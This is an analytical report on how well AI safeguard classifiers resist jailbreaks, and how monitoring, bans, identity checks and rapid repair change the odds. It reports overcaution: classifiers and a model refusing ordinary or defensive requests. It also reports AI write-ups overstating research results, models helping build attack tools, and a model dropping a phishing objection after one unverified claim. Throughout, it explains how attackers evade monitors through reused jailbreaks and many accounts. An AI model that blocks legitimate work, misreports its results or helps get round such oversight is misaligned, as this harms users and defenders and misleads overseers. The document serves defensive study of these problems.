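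Part of these classifiers' apparent strength therefore comes from avoiding difficult distinctions. Anthropic's early prototype resisted attack partly by refusing far too many ordinary requests. Fable 5 does something similar within a few subjects and rarely blocks requests about anything else. This is a sensible compromise for a general-purpose product, but it doesn't show that a classifier can reliably tell a vaccine researcher from someone developing a weapon.

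Blocking defenders can also make attacks worse. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence*, a newsletter by security researchers at the network company Cisco, describes a breach in July 2026 at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's main cloud-based language model refused to analyse evidence from the attack, which delayed the response. Cisco Talos calls this a "safety penalty" and notes that attackers can avoid it by using models without restrictions.

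### A scale for how bad a jailbreak is

The dispute in June was hard to settle because "jailbreak" covers everything from a mild embarrassment to a tool for attacking power grids. After Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with partners in the industry. It scores each jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain measures how far beyond their existing tools the jailbreak takes an attacker. The top score is for output at the level of a domain expert, or that greatly speeds up experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
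- Breadth measures how many different targets and kinds of attack the same technique works for. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization measures how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability measures how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. One that is already public gets the full score, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted researcher has kept confidential, gets zero.

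The scores add up to a level of none, low, medium, high or critical. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level, for example if a narrow jailbreak has revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the level is "none", however easy or well known the jailbreak is.

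A jailbreak's severity also depends on the date. In Anthropic's Log4Shell example, the same answer from a jailbroken model counts as a large capability gain in December 2021 but scores zero today. Severity can also rise over time. A jailbreak scores low on discoverability while one researcher keeps it secret, but high once someone posts it online.

Anthropic says eight other models could reproduce the most worrying output in Amazon's report, so the scale would presumably rate that finding "none". That rating is reasonable, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, which had just lost its best product for nearly three weeks over the finding. The scale would be more credible if someone other than the model's developer did the scoring.

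Measuring gain against other available models can also understate the danger. If several companies release equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what the others already provide, so each jailbreak would score low even though the combined danger was high. The scale works for deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but a government can't use it to judge whether the models on the market are safe as a group.

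### What attackers' own logs show

In August 2026, Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* presented evidence from real attackers. AI coding tools keep records of what users type, and some attackers had accidentally left theirs exposed online. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reported that the attackers had mostly used closed commercial models. Their tools included Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini.

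The safeguards gave little protection on any of these platforms. Most attackers got the models to comply without any sophisticated technique. One beginner, who apparently controlled nearly 2,000 hijacked televisions, had a model build a tool for using them to knock websites offline. The model eventually objected and kept objecting, but only after it had written a basic working version. In another case, a model warned that a bulk email scheme was close to phishing, then dropped its objection after the user made a single unverified claim. When a model refused a third attacker's request, the attacker switched to an uncensored model, which completed the task.

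Attackers' skill still mattered a great deal. Beginners got programs that technically worked but that they could hardly improve or repair. Experienced attackers built effective systems for breaking into computers, or set up pipelines for finding unknown vulnerabilities. A safeguard that stops only beginners may therefore leave most of the danger in place.

These logs are probably better evidence about the models' own refusals than about separate classifiers. Cisco Talos does not single out Fable 5, and some earlier models, such as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, had no classifier that blocked cyberattacks. The logs also can't provide a success rate, because they come from people careless enough to expose their files, and someone who gave up after one refusal would have left little to find. But careless people are unlikely to be the best attackers, so it is not reassuring that so many of them succeeded.

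The catch rates that OpenAI reported for GPT-5.6's monitoring system came from prepared tests, not live traffic. FAR.AI's leaderboard provides an outside measure for Google, but it also used prepared attacks. Neither source gives the share of real attackers who fail, which a company could calculate only if it knew about the attackers it missed.

### Has anyone found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5?

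No universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or its successors appears to have been publicly reported and confirmed by early December 2026. Anthropic stated on 30 June that nobody had found one for Fable 5, and FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks that summer failed to produce one. These results are encouraging, given that AISI had broken every system it tested up to the end of 2025.

Anthropic's September statement about Fable 5.1 was narrower, since it mentioned only "critical severity" jailbreaks. On the company's scale, a universal jailbreak that took months to develop and remained secret would get the top score for breadth but zero for discoverability, so it might not reach the critical level. Anthropic described jailbreaking Fable 5.1's safeguards as extremely difficult but not impossible.

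There were certainly lesser jailbreaks. In *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11*, the AI security group 0DIN counted 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, a fall of more than 90% from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5. Part of the fall may be due to less testing, since the June shutdown interrupted 0DIN's work and the group expected to find more. The count also doesn't show how much each jailbreak unlocked.

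The most worrying attackers would not announce a success. A bounty hunter who finds a universal jailbreak can earn money and a reputation by reporting it, but an intelligence agency would keep it secret and use it sparingly. The public record is therefore much better evidence that hobbyists and paid testers have failed than that states have failed.

### Months without a known disaster

No publicly known catastrophe has been traced to a jailbroken Fable model. To see how little this can show, suppose that such disasters happen at random at an average rate of r per year. The chance of seeing none in t years is

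e^(−rt).

The period from 1 July to 5 December 2026 is about 0.43 years. If disasters happened at a rate of one a year, which would be intolerable, the chance of none in that period would be 65%. At one every ten years, it would be 96%. The absence of a disaster in those months is therefore only about one and a half times as likely under the lower rate as under the higher one. The rate would have to be about seven disasters a year for the chance of none to fall to 5%.

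Even this calculation is generous, because it assumes that harm appears immediately and that investigators can trace it to the model. Developing a biological weapon could take much longer than five months. A successful cyberattack may go unnoticed for a long time, and investigators may never learn that the attacker used AI. Cisco's findings were possible only because some attackers left their files exposed.

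The lack of a publicly known catastrophe also can't be credited to the classifiers alone. Grok 4.5 has been public too, with much weaker safeguards, and nobody has publicly traced a catastrophe to it either. Few people may want to cause mass harm, or those who do may lack the materials, patience or practical skill. Models less capable than Fable 5 may also be less useful to them.

The record is evidence against the most pessimistic view, that large numbers of people are ready to cause a catastrophe and need only a chatbot's help. If that were true, the ease of jailbreaking some models would probably have led to disasters by now. The record is much weaker evidence about the risk from a small, well-funded group that needs one jailbreak and can take a year to find it.

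## What older contests and past forecasts suggest

Companies haven't used safeguard classifiers on their leading models for long enough to show whether attackers or defenders will win in the long run. Makers of ciphers, operating systems and spam filters have faced determined opponents for decades, with very different results. In cryptography, the defender now has an enormous advantage. Attackers still break into well-made software, but they need far more skill than they once did. Spam filters miss some junk every day, but nearly everyone uses them.

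### Ciphers

For most of history, codebreakers beat codemakers. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* recounts that ciphers date back thousands of years, yet the Allies and Germany could still read many of each other's messages in the Second World War. Codebreakers defeated the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in 1999, 24 years after its introduction, largely because its keys were too short. Its successor, the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), dates from 2001, and experts still believe it is secure in practice.

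Each binary digit (bit) added to an encryption key doubles the number of possible keys an attacker must search and adds almost no work for the user. A DES key has 56 bits, so there are 2^56 possible keys, or about 72 quadrillion. The shortest AES key has 128 bits. A machine that could try every DES key in one day would need 2^72 days to try every AES key of that length, which is nearly a billion times the age of the universe. Language-model classifiers have not shown a comparable advantage for the defender. In experiments by Howe and colleagues, using ten times as much compute for defence increased the compute needed for an attack by less than a factor of ten.

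Ciphers also have an advantage that no safeguard classifier has, because a cipher works for whoever holds the key and doesn't need to distinguish good people from bad ones. A nurse who asks about live vaccines has no equivalent of a key to set her question apart from a poisoner's.

Cryptographers can also state exactly what they have to prevent. In one standard definition, the attacker chooses two messages of equal length, the defender picks one at random and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which it was. The cipher is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can be right noticeably more than half the time. This definition doesn't depend on what the messages mean. Safeguard developers have no comparable definition because, as Rando and colleagues point out, "harmful" is hard to define formally.

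A precise definition isn't enough. Vision researchers had one, and their best classifier still fails on a quarter of attacked pictures. They had to match existing categories, such as "cat", whereas cryptographers could invent any way of scrambling a message and discard the ones that failed.

People trust AES because experts have spent 25 years attacking the same published design without success, not because anyone has proved it secure. Anthropic and OpenAI keep parts of their classifiers secret and change them often, so no version has had nearly as much scrutiny.

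### Ordinary software

In November 1988, a graduate student released the Morris worm, a program that copied itself from computer to computer. By a common estimate, it infected about 6,000 machines, a tenth of the internet at the time. By 2019, Zerodium, a company that bought unpublished software flaws, offered up to $2.5 million for a way to take over an Android phone without any action by its owner. Flaws still existed, but most criminals could no longer find or afford the best ones.

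Gleave and his colleagues compared the two fields in 2023 and wrote that exploiting machine-learning systems was "often alarmingly easy". The best-guarded models have since become more like well-made software. Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* (2026), the notes to a podcast interview with Gleave, says a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's or Anthropic's safeguards. It likens these jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws that are valuable to their finders because the maker doesn't know about them. AISI was often much faster when it had inside information.

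Software became more secure partly because engineers learned to rule out whole classes of mistakes. Google reported in 2024 that memory errors had fallen from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities to 24% in about five years, after its programmers began writing new code in languages that prevent such errors. For small programs, engineers can sometimes prove that the code does what its specification requires. In 2009, a team in Australia did this for seL4, an operating system core of about 8,700 lines of code.

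Both methods depend on rules that a computer can check, such as "never write outside this block of memory". No one has a checkable rule for "never help a poisoner". Safeguard developers therefore mostly have to block one kind of attack at a time, as software companies did when they relied on patches.

The rules are clearer in some subjects than in others, though. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that biology has a clearer boundary between safe and dangerous requests, partly because of BioTIER, a guide from the nonprofit SecureBio that sorts requests by risk. In chemistry, international treaties name the weapons, but the sensitive part is manufacturing, which has many legitimate uses. Computer security may be harder still. A rootkit, which hides an intruder's presence in a computer, is written much like an ordinary driver, the software that lets a computer use a printer or a keyboard.

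FAR.AI's tests fit this pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 were fairly robust on biology and much weaker on chemical, radiological, nuclear and explosives questions. Gleave also gave a more mundane explanation, that companies started with biology and need about a year to get a safeguard ready for use. If he is right, part of the gap will close as they work on the other subjects.

### Spam and malware

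In January 2004, Bill Gates predicted that the spam problem would be solved within two years. It wasn't, but filters became very good. Google said in 2023 that Gmail blocked more than 99.9% of spam, phishing and malware, or nearly 15 billion messages a day. If the block rate were exactly 99.9%, about 15 million unwanted messages would still get through every day.

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Fred Cohen proved that no program can correctly identify every computer virus, using the same kind of argument that Amer and colleagues later applied to language-model filters. People kept buying antivirus software, and most were right to, because a program that catches nearly all viruses is still worth having.

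The spam filter is the most like a safeguard classifier of the three older defences. It has to classify a stranger's text by its likely purpose without blocking ordinary messages, and the sender can reword the text and try again. Spam has no exact definition either, since people disagree about which newsletters are junk.

The big difference is what the attacker needs, and a spammer needs many messages to get through. Suppose a spammer pays $100 to send a million messages, and one recipient in 100,000 spends $50. Without a filter, the spammer takes in $500. With a filter that blocks 99.9% of the messages, 1,000 still arrive, but they bring in only 50 cents on average, so the spammer loses money.

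A classifier as good as a spam filter could do a lot against bulk scams and phishing, where profits depend on scale, but little against a patient attacker who wants help with a biological weapon and needs to succeed only once. If one attempt in a thousand worked and gave the attacker everything they were missing, they would need about a thousand attempts on average. By comparison, AISI's automated attack on Anthropic's earlier classifiers used about 660,000 queries.

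### FAR.AI's forecast of 2023

In March 2023, Gleave and his colleagues gave a 20% probability that adversarial robustness would be solved before transformative AI, 45% that it would be solved afterwards, and 35% that it never would be. Transformative AI generally means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. They counted robustness as solved if nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attacks still caused smaller losses.

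Their 20% allowed for the chance that an insight might greatly improve robustness, or that robustness might improve gradually along with general ability. They noted that even superhuman systems have obvious gaps, such as KataGo's trouble with Go positions that require careful counting. Perhaps such systems only imitate intelligence, and truly intelligent ones would be much harder to fool. But if so, transformative AI was probably decades away, so the argument would appeal mostly to people who expected slow progress.

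Events since 2023 have weakened that argument. AI has progressed very quickly, which leaves less time to solve robustness first. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen only to about 75%, and KataGo still lost to new attacks after extra training. The hope of gradual progress has more support, because breaking the best language-model safeguards now takes many hours of expert work. However, Davies attributes most of that improvement to companies' deliberate effort and little of it to smarter models.

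Gleave has become more optimistic. Gleave (2024) called jailbreaks "far from a solved problem" in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*. In 2026, he told Cognitive Revolution that he now thought defenders had the advantage, "with the right technologies", when a model would have to give detailed help with a harmful request over several turns. He had spent the previous decade arguing that attackers had the advantage. His change of mind deserves some weight because he runs an organisation that breaks these systems and has seen the best of them withstand attack.

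His reason is that this kind of attack requires much more than fooling an image classifier. An image attack only has to change one label, whereas a jailbroken model has to understand the harmful goal and pursue it for thousands of tokens without any monitor flagging it. If a monitor had a 5% chance of flagging each paragraph, independently, a 40-paragraph answer would get through only 13% of the time. The weak point is again the assumption of independence, because a disguise that hides one paragraph may well hide the next.

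Gleave remained pessimistic about dual-use requests, where the same answer could help an attacker or a defender. His optimism also didn't extend to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. FAR.AI tests every leading open-weight release and has never needed more than a few hours to break one.

Gleave and his colleagues gave a later solution a 45% chance, mainly because they expected more money for research and cheaper research. They thought that once much of the world economy depended on vulnerable AI systems, spending on robustness would rival all of today's spending on information security, or even a country's defence budget. AI could also lower the cost of research by doing some of it. They took the history of ciphers as a sign that defenders can gain a lasting advantage after a long run of failures.

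The incentives have already become stronger for some companies. Anthropic lost the use of Fable 5 for nearly three weeks over a narrow jailbreak, and its competitors will have noticed. But xAI released Grok 4.5 with weak safeguards in most subjects, so the incentives evidently don't affect every developer equally.

The 35% for "never" came from the observation that progress in machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders. Gleave and his colleagues would be surprised if attacks from 2020 worked on the systems of 2040, but not if new attacks did. They also pointed out that human intelligence doesn't make people robust, since some cult members have given up their possessions, their freedom and their lives. But they noted that perfect robustness is possible in very narrow tasks, such as noughts and crosses, and that a system might learn to detect attacks and adapt while in use.

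The record so far fits this pattern of new attacks replacing old ones. The techniques in FAR.AI's leaderboard, most of them already known, failed against the two strongest models, but the attack that broke Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier classifiers in February was new.

None of the three probabilities can be scored yet. The 20% estimate now looks too low if the question is only about detailed biological help from the best-guarded models. It looks about right or even too high for AI systems in general, because the definition of "solved" covers every model that could contribute to a catastrophe, including the weakest.

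### A contest on robust accuracy

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, ran a contest in which his group paid for forecasts of the best results on four benchmarks in June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. One was robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The others were MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems; MMLU, multiple-choice exams in many subjects; and Something Something v2, a test of recognising actions in videos. The table shows the forecasts for June 2022.

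| Benchmark | Median forecast | Actual result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robust accuracy was the only one of the four to fall short of the forecast. The record had been 65.9% at the end of 2020, so the forecasters expected it to rise by 4.5 percentage points over eighteen months, but it rose by only 0.7. It did not pass the forecast figure of 70.4% until 2023. The result on MATH was almost what the forecasters had expected for 2025.

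The forecasters missed by much less on robustness than on MATH. The robustness result fell inside their range, though towards the edge, while the MATH and MMLU results fell outside their 90% ranges. The forecasters had little reason to work hard, since each benchmark's $5,000 prize pool was spread over four years and 60 to 70 participants, or about $20 per person per question. The website also limited how uncertain some forecasts could be.

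Steinhardt's later review, *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), scored only the MATH and MMLU forecasts. The contest therefore has only one scored year of robustness forecasts, and those covered small images and an attacker with full access to the model. This is reasonable evidence that people can overestimate progress on robustness while underestimating progress in other areas, but it can't show how quickly safeguards for language models will improve.

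### Few forecasts on jailbreaks

Very few public forecasts about jailbreak resistance have both clear criteria and enough participants to be worth scoring. The closest long-running question on the forecasting site Metaculus is *When will image recognition be made robust against unrestricted adversaries?* An unrestricted adversary may submit any picture, not just a slightly altered version of an existing one. In 2018, Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* set up a contest of this kind, in which a classifier had to tell birds from bicycles. An attacker won by finding a picture that every human labeller called a bicycle and the classifier confidently called a bird.

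In October 2025, the median answer on Metaculus was 2 September 2026. By June 2026, eight months later, it had slipped by fourteen months to 13 November 2027. The question had only about 80 forecasters, and many of their answers were probably out of date, since the range shown in October 2025 began in August 2024, more than a year earlier. The median is therefore weak evidence of what an informed forecaster would now expect.

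One forecast about jailbreaks was clear enough to test, and it was wrong. In June 2024, David "davidad" Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, predicted that jailbreaks would be a solved problem by the end of the year. He meant roughly that a company could offer the public a model with dangerous abilities and reliably expect users not to gain access to those abilities. A market on the prediction site Manifold, *Will 'jailbreaks' in large language models be solved in principle* (2024), would resolve "yes" if three respected experts publicly agreed that this had happened. With about two weeks to go, traders put the chance of a "yes" at 4%.

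Dalrymple had based his prediction on "circuit breakers", a method that trains a model to scramble its internal activations when it begins to produce something harmful. In September, three models built partly on this method remained unbroken in a competition with about 500 entrants. However, a commenter on the market noted that models from the same family refused to explain how to grow roses, and outside researchers developed an attack that worked well against the method. As with many image defences, the early results were strong partly because the attacks were weak, and some of the robustness made the models less useful to ordinary users.

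Carlini (2024), in *You should forecast the future of AI*, tried to make such predictions easier to check. He wrote roughly 30 questions on what AI will be able to do, asked readers for probabilities or 90% ranges, and offered to remind them of their answers every January from 2026 to 2030. A small Manifold market, *Open-weight SOTA AI system that can reliably withstand jailbreaking*, uses one of his questions. The standard is ordinary software such as Linux or Chrome, so the model doesn't have to be perfect, but researchers must not have published ways to break it.

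The market's seven traders gave a 51% chance that such a model would exist by January 2027 and an 83% chance by January 2030. The first figure looks far too high, given how quickly FAR.AI breaks every leading open-weight model. With so few traders, that figure may reflect one person's opinion.

### Will automated research solve the problem?

Gleave and his colleagues thought that AI might eventually make robustness research much cheaper. This was speculation in 2023, but AI now does a good deal of research. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), the evaluator METR reported that the length of the tasks AI can complete, mostly in software, was doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year. METR measures a task's length by how long it would take a skilled person, and reports the length at which a model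 succeeds half the time. That length was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, it was up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

AI's most dramatic results have been in mathematics. In November 2026, researchers used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (November 2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. That question, open since the late 1970s, concerns how many additions and multiplications certain calculations require. If AI can settle questions that people failed to answer for decades, the failure to solve adversarial examples in a little over a decade is weaker evidence that the problem can't be solved.

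But a program such as Lean can check every step of a proof, so an AI system can try thousands of ideas and keep the one that works. Robustness research has no equivalent check, because a weak defence can look strong when the test is weak. An automated researcher rewarded for good test results could produce weak defences faster than anyone could break them.

The research group Epoch AI found signs of this problem in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. Two newer models, which already knew of the human method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

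Epoch AI's result covers a single task and may soon be out of date at the doubling rate METR reported. Still, inventing a better training method is much closer to robustness research than proving a theorem is. Overstating results is also a worse problem in robustness research than in most fields, because designers of defences have so often trusted their own tests.

Finding attacks is the easiest part of robustness research to check, since anyone can see whether a classifier blocked a request, even if judging the model's answer takes more work. Automation will therefore probably improve attacks before it improves defences. Companies can train their classifiers on those attacks, but outsiders will have them too.

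Some experiments will also remain expensive even if automated researchers become cheap. Cognitive Revolution reports that FAR.AI can train a near-copy of a small open model for about $100,000, while a larger one costs around $2 million. At those prices, testing one idea from each of a thousand automated researchers would cost between $100 million and $2 billion. Classifiers and probes are much cheaper to train, so automated research may improve them first.

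Automated research helps defenders most if a robust defense exists to be found. Gleave and his colleagues describe the hopeful case as a solution that is hard to discover but, once known, extremely hard to break, as AES has been. In that case, more research leads to the solution sooner, and attackers gain little from their own research. If no such solution exists, automation may only speed up both sides.

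### Theorems and better questions

Research can produce better methods, but it can't overturn a correct theorem that limits them. Matrix multiplication, a basic operation in most computing, is an example. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers in the obvious way takes about n³ steps. Decades of work had reduced the exponent to about 2.37, and many researchers expected it to reach 2. As Andreas Maier describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (November 2026), OpenAI published an AI-generated method in October that lowered the exponent to 9/4. In November it added an AI-generated proof that no method can do better, which rules out an exponent of 2.

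If a policy is undecidable, even a superintelligent researcher can't build a safeguard that enforces it perfectly on texts of any length. But that limit applies only to this problem, and researchers can work on a different one.

In 1949, Claude Shannon proved that keeping a message perfectly secret from an attacker with unlimited computing power generally requires a key at least as long as the message. A two-gigabyte film would need a two-gigabyte key, which the two sides would have to share in advance and never reuse. The proof still holds, but cryptographers decided to protect messages only from attackers with a realistic amount of computing power, and for that a key of 128 ones and zeros is enough.

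Safeguard researchers might do better to limit the attacker similarly, by aiming for a classifier that an attacker with 10,000 attempts has less than a 1% chance of fooling, rather than one that no prompt can fool. They would still need to define harmful help, so this might work first in a narrow part of biology where experts largely agree on what counts. They could also give approved users a credential, which would act as a key. The classifier could then be much stricter with everyone else, and would no longer have to tell a vaccine researcher from a poisoner by their words alone.

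Or they could remove dangerous material from the model's training data, as Gleave favours and as OpenAI did for its open-weight model gpt-oss. Testers can then check whether the model can give dangerous help at all, which is easier to measure than whether any prompt could extract it. This approach suits specialised knowledge about pathogens better than computer security, because writing and repairing software requires knowing how it fails.

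## How monitoring, bans and fast repair change the odds

A classifier that some attacks get past can still prevent harm if the company notices the attempts and responds in time. Redwood Research's *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI* discusses how a company could manage catastrophic misuse of its models without first solving adversarial robustness. Most available measures limit how many tries an attacker gets or how long a successful jailbreak keeps working.

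### Repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt to get past a classifier has a 0.1% chance of success, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n attempts succeeds is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If a classifier stops 99.9% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. The classifier therefore gives little protection against someone who can keep trying without being banned. If the company bans an account after 20 blocked attempts, the chance falls to about 2%. But an attacker with 50 accounts can still make 1,000 attempts, which raises the chance back to 63%.

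The protection then depends on what an account costs. An attacker needs about 50 accounts per success on average, which comes to $100 if accounts cost $2 each. If every new account needs a verified identity that costs $1,000 to fake or buy, a success costs $50,000 with the same classifier.

AISI's $330 attack on Anthropic's earlier classifiers used accounts that were exempt from bans. AISI expects that repeated flags would probably have led to bans on ordinary accounts. If the classifier had blocked half of the 660,000 queries and each account had lasted for 20 blocks, the attack would have used up 16,500 accounts. Even at $2 each, they would have cost $33,000.

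Real attempts are not independent. Some attackers may have no method that works. If half of them succeed on 0.2% of attempts and the other half never succeed, the average is still 0.1%, but an attacker picked at random has only a 43% chance of succeeding at least once in 1,000 attempts. A bigger problem for the defender is that people can reuse a jailbreak. After the first success, the next request may have a nearly 100% chance of working, and the attacker can send it from a new account with no history of blocks or give the method to someone else.

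Bans therefore help mostly while the attacker is still searching for a jailbreak. Once one works reliably, the classifier stops blocking the attacker's requests, so they no longer count towards a ban. AI Frontiers' *Can We Stop Bad Actors From Manipulating AI?* (2025) points out that attackers can also do part of the search on open-weight models, where no company can detect or ban them, and then try the results on a hosted model.

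### Bans and identity checks

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes how a company could measure how much protection bans add. In its example, the attacker is a novice working alone with less than $30,000. The company verifies its customers' identities, suspends accounts that repeatedly make suspicious requests, and bans users who continue after a warning.

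To keep the test manageable, the company tells its red-teamers when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty to their scores instead of banning them. The time a separate team takes to get around the identity check determines the penalty.

Suppose a harmful project needs r answers, and an attacker with an unguarded model would request Q of them a day. If evading the safeguards for r requests takes E(r) days in total, then

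p_guarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unguarded(r/Q),

where each p is the chance of success after the number of days in brackets. A project that needs 100 answers at five a day takes 20 days without safeguards. If evasion adds 60 days, the attacker has the same chance of success after 80 days as they would otherwise have had after 20. If nine out of ten such attackers would give up before day 80, the safeguards prevent about 90% of the successes.

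Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. Its main advantage over a success rate alone is that the company can compare its result with the patience of real attackers.

Bans also affect innocent people, and losing an account is much worse than having one request blocked. An ordinary user who sends 1,000 requests a month to a classifier with a 0.1% false-positive rate gets about one wrong block. If the rate for biologists is 2%, a biologist who sends the same number gets about 20, enough for a ban under the simple rule above. A block count is even weaker evidence of an attack when the classifier has a wide safety margin, like Fable 5's, because such a classifier deliberately blocks requests that are probably harmless. To reduce wrongful bans, the company can count only the most serious blocks, have a person check before a ban, or set different limits for professionals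 whose identity it has verified. Each of these measures costs money or gives some attackers more attempts before a ban.

Identity checks also do little against stolen accounts, which come with a verified owner and often a clean history. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that some attempts at misuse in 2026 involved stolen business credentials, and that these are hard to detect without watching for abnormal behaviour. For example, if someone suddenly starts using a bank's account to ask about pathogens, the change may reveal more than any single question.

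### The review burden

When harmful requests are rare, most of a monitor's flags are mistakes, just as most of a classifier's blocks are. If one request in 100,000 is harmful and a monitor detects 99% of harmful requests but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest, only about one flag in 100 is correct.

A service with 100 million requests a day would get about 100,000 flags a day. At five minutes per flag, checking them would take more than 1,000 full-time reviewers. A stronger model could screen the flags first, but its mistakes would then matter too.

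Counting flags across a whole account makes attackers much easier to detect. If false flags were independent, an ordinary user who averages one a month would have about a one in nine million chance of getting ten or more in a given month. An attacker who needs 100 harmful answers would collect about 20 flags, even from a much weaker monitor that flags only 20% of harmful requests, and would have a more than 99% chance of reaching ten before finishing the project.

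The independence assumption fails here too. A toxicologist may trigger false flags every day, so many of the accounts with ten flags will belong to toxicologists. Similarly, a jailbreak that hides one harmful request from the monitor will probably hide the next 99.

### Monitoring across accounts

AISI thinks improving classifiers may not be enough to stop automated attacks like its own, because the method can keep finding new weaknesses. It recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many interactions. A long search produces a series of blocked requests, which this kind of monitoring can look for.

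Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a system that works across accounts:

1. An ordinary monitor scores each conversation for suspiciousness.
2. The system converts the conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and groups it with similar conversations from other accounts.
3. When a group has gathered enough suspicious material, a language model examines the most suspicious conversations together and decides whether they belong to one attack.

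The researchers tested the new system on simulated traffic containing computer-security attacks spread over many accounts. With ten harmless conversations for every harmful one, the system caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations, while an ordinary monitor caught 75% and wrongly flagged 2.7%. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the new system caught 65.8% of attacks and the ordinary monitor caught 55%, and each wrongly flagged about 1.5% of harmless conversations. The new system added negligible delay to about 99% of traffic.

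Six red-teamers then spent two months attacking successive versions with full access to the system. They made more than 100,000 attacks from 1,159 user accounts. The system also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because the attackers kept reusing variants of the same jailbreak when they switched accounts. This is useful evidence for AISI's recommendation, since a jailbreak is so valuable to an attacker because it can be reused.

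The improvement is modest, and the test was easier than live traffic would be. If only one conversation in 100,000 were harmful, a false-positive rate of 1.5% would mean about 1,500 wrong flags for every harmful conversation. Brown and colleagues conclude that their monitor helps but "does not solve" distributed misuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*, an earlier study, similarly found that its cross-conversation monitor reduced misuse but that attackers could often get around it.

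Monitoring also has a theoretical limit. In *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved that when a company can't link an attacker's accounts and the attacker can keep retrying, no monitor that relies only on the requests and account records can reliably stop a distributed attack without often blocking legitimate use. They conclude that the defender also needs something like a reliable way to link identities or a cost for each new one. If new accounts are nearly free, then, better monitoring is limited in the same way as bans.

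### Thirty days of data

To look for patterns across requests, a company has to store them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it began requiring business customers who had no-storage agreements to let it keep their prompts and answers for 30 days. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* explains that some attacks, including large espionage campaigns, can be detected only by looking across many requests. Employees can open a conversation only if a system has flagged it for potential serious harm or the customer has asked in writing, and a tamper-proof log records each access.

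Many customers still objected, especially in regulated industries where rules restrict who may see client information. Willing (2026) reported in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that the company backed away from the requirement in September after these objections. Under its replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, customers can keep the data in cloud storage they control. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data and send any flags to the customer's own staff. On 23 November, Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that enterprise customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

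This answers the privacy objection well for a bank, which has its own reasons to investigate a stolen password. It would work badly if the customer were the attacker, because the attacker would receive the flags. How well it works therefore depends heavily on how carefully Anthropic decides who is eligible.

Some eligible customers can also use the models with no stored data until they move to the new system. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says that the real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still apply to these customers, but the company loses the stored history it had called necessary in June. Everyone else's data is still stored for thirty days by default, so Anthropic never has more than one month of a six-month project's history unless something triggers an investigation early on.

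### Bounties and rapid repair

A company can also fix its classifier after a jailbreak appears. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a classifier could learn from a single example. For each of six types of jailbreak, they took one that had succeeded and had a language model write up to 1,000 similar ones. They then retrained an input classifier on these and on harmless requests, and set its threshold so that the refusal rate stayed about the same.

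Retraining the classifier reduced the success rate of the same types of jailbreak more than 240-fold, and that of unseen variants more than 15-fold. The average success rate after retraining was 12% without the extra examples and about 1.3% with all of them.

The 15-fold figure is more relevant because real attackers change their methods after a repair. It may still be too optimistic, since the researchers chose the variants in advance and nobody developed new attacks against the repaired classifier. Peng and colleagues warn that attackers who knew how the repair worked might be able to exploit it.

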